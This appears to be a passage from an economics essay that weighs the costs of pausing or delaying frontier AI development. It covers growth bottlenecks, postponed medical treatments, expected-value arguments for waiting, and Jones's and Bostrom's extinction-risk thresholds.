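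According to the blog Conversable Economist, Charles Jones, who worked on both papers, notes that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The blog adds that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, delaying any of them would have been expensive, even though none raised the long-run rate.

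Jones and Tonetti calculate that productivity growth in American business from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines and workers improved as they did. Most of the gain came from using machines for new tasks, so a freeze that stopped AI from taking on new tasks could be very costly over decades. A short scaling pause would do much less damage, because firms could keep automating tasks that existing models can do.

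The opposing forecasts come mostly from people who expect AI to remove the weak links quickly. Moll and Imas quote Amodei's figure of 10% to 15% growth a year, Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30% or more in his essay *Situational Awareness*, and advice from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts 30% growth by 2040, arguing in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

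The two sides can agree about the mechanism and still disagree about its timing. Society would lose little in most years from a one-year delay to the frontier if human labour remains essential to a few tasks for decades, but the same delay would postpone an enormous gain if AI and robots are about to take over the last of those tasks. Experience with past inventions supports the slower view, although none of them could do research without people.

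Moll and Imas's baseline, in which AI adds two to three percentage points to annual growth, seems a reasonable guide for a pause in the next few years. If later models supply half of that gain, a one-year delay that laboratories never make up would eventually leave American output $300 billion to $450 billion a year lower. The loss would reach the trillions only if AI could soon do most cognitive work and the rest of the economy kept up.

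### Treatments that come later

GDP counts what people pay for a medicine but leaves out most of the value of being alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values an additional year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose a new treatment would save 20,000 Americans a year and give each of them ten more years. Delaying it by one year would mean losing 200,000 years of life, worth $50 billion. That is more than the entire output loss attributed to capability in the table's modest scenario.

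The global numbers are much larger, since about 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). If new treatments would prevent 1% of those deaths and a delay in AI postponed those treatments by a year, about 620,000 people would die who could have lived longer, and later catch-up in AI progress would not help them. However, existing models already speed up parts of drug design, so only some future treatments depend on better models.

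Better models also cannot make a patient's disease progress faster so that researchers can see sooner whether a drug works. Bostrom expects that even systems close to human ability would not lower death rates quickly, because many treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world. Suppose researchers need four years to find a drug and eight years to test it. If AI halves the search time, patients get the drug after ten years instead of twelve.

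But long trials may postpone the loss from a pause without reducing it. If the model that would have found the drug arrives a year late, the trials start a year late, and because they take just as long either way, the treatment arrives a year late too.

A shortage of trial capacity would reduce the loss from a delay. If hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and researchers already propose 150, a model that suggests more drugs only lengthens the queue. To increase the number of new treatments, it would have to help researchers choose better drugs to test. If 12% of the tested drugs worked instead of 10%, the same 100 trials would produce two more treatments each year. A pause would delay that improvement, but governments could get more treatments during the pause by paying for more trials.

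### What a delay could be worth

A delay has economic benefits if it prevents harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast to adopt a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may cause serious damage. They find that when society learns about the danger over time, adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

Waiting can raise the expected value of a new technology. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 100 over its lifetime, 5 of them in the first year, but has a 10% chance of also causing irreversible damage worth 200. If society adopts it at once, the expected value is 100 − 20 = 80. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, society loses the first year's 5 but can reject the technology if it is, so the expected value is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5.

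Faster growth can strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose the technology improves so quickly that its lifetime benefits are worth 200 and the possible damage 400, while the first year is still worth only 5. The value of waiting rises from 5.5 to 15.5, because society gives up the same amount but protects itself from a larger loss. Acemoglu and Lensman, using a much fuller model, also find that faster growth calls for slower adoption if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

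The main reply is that delaying adoption can also delay learning about AI's harms. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption can be better, especially if society can reverse it. Gans also warns that uncertain regulation can discourage innovation, citing a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after manufacturers faced a possible extension of their legal liability.

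A scaling pause avoids part of this conflict, because people keep using existing models and finding out what goes wrong, though what they learn has to apply to larger models too. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is about adoption, so it also supports narrower measures, such as keeping a new model out of hospitals or power stations until regulators understand it. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the two economists favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular industries.

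Jones's 2023 paper deals with the worst possible harm, human extinction. In its simplest version, each additional year of AI progress raises consumption by g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Another year of progress is worthwhile if

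g > δ × v.

We can use the same rule to judge a pause. A one-year pause that permanently lowers consumption by 0.4% is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.4/6, or about 0.07 percentage points. If it lowers consumption by 13%, it has to reduce the chance by about two points. Anyone who thinks a year of additional safety work would reduce the risk by several points should accept even the 13% loss in the extreme scenario. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a pause would not change it, should accept neither loss.

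In a related comparison, Sytsma estimates that a world without autonomous agents until 2045 (Tool World) would need other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP to be as good as a world with them (Agent World), depending on how strongly society dislikes risk. For a $30 trillion economy, that is $36 trillion to $84 trillion. At $10 million a life, the usual American figure that Jones cites, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so reducing the chance of losing all of them by 1 to 2.5 percentage points would make up the difference.

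Over longer periods, Jones's answer depends on how much people value additional wealth once they are rich. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year at an annual extinction risk of 1%. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society should continue for 40 years, with consumption rising 55-fold and a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of additional consumption falls faster, as in many economic models, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society shouldn't start in either case. Jones presents these results as a way to think about the trade-off, not as policy advice, according to Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024).

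Medical benefits change the result because additional years of life keep much of their value as people get richer, while additional money matters less and less. Jones finds that society could rationally accept a large risk of extinction if AI would also greatly reduce ordinary deaths. Bostrom mentions another reply, from an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, that richer societies can afford to spend more on safety, so faster growth could shorten the period when humanity can destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to protect itself well.

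Weak links, however, make a delay more attractive, provided that people use the time to protect them. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the benefits of AI come late because a few tasks hold back the rest, but the harm may come early because damage to a single task can disrupt the whole system. An AI that is superhuman only at software would add little to GDP, yet a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

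Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it would extend the average to only 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

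That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When waiting can make AI safer, the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. If the risk at launch is 20%, a year's delay therefore has to reduce it by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, because waiting achieves too little when safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary when it is very fast.

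Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study a finished system. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop that system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. This supports delaying release more than pausing scaling today. But the argument assumes that safety research progresses more slowly on current models, whereas Amodei now supports a slowdown partly because current models have become so informative about later ones. If Amodei is right, some of the fast progress that Bostrom expects later is already possible.

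In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, though many of them care about future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a high risk of extinction in return for a very long life, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes that risk. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't think only existing people's interests matter, but wanted to examine them separately. His 2003 paper showed that when future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.
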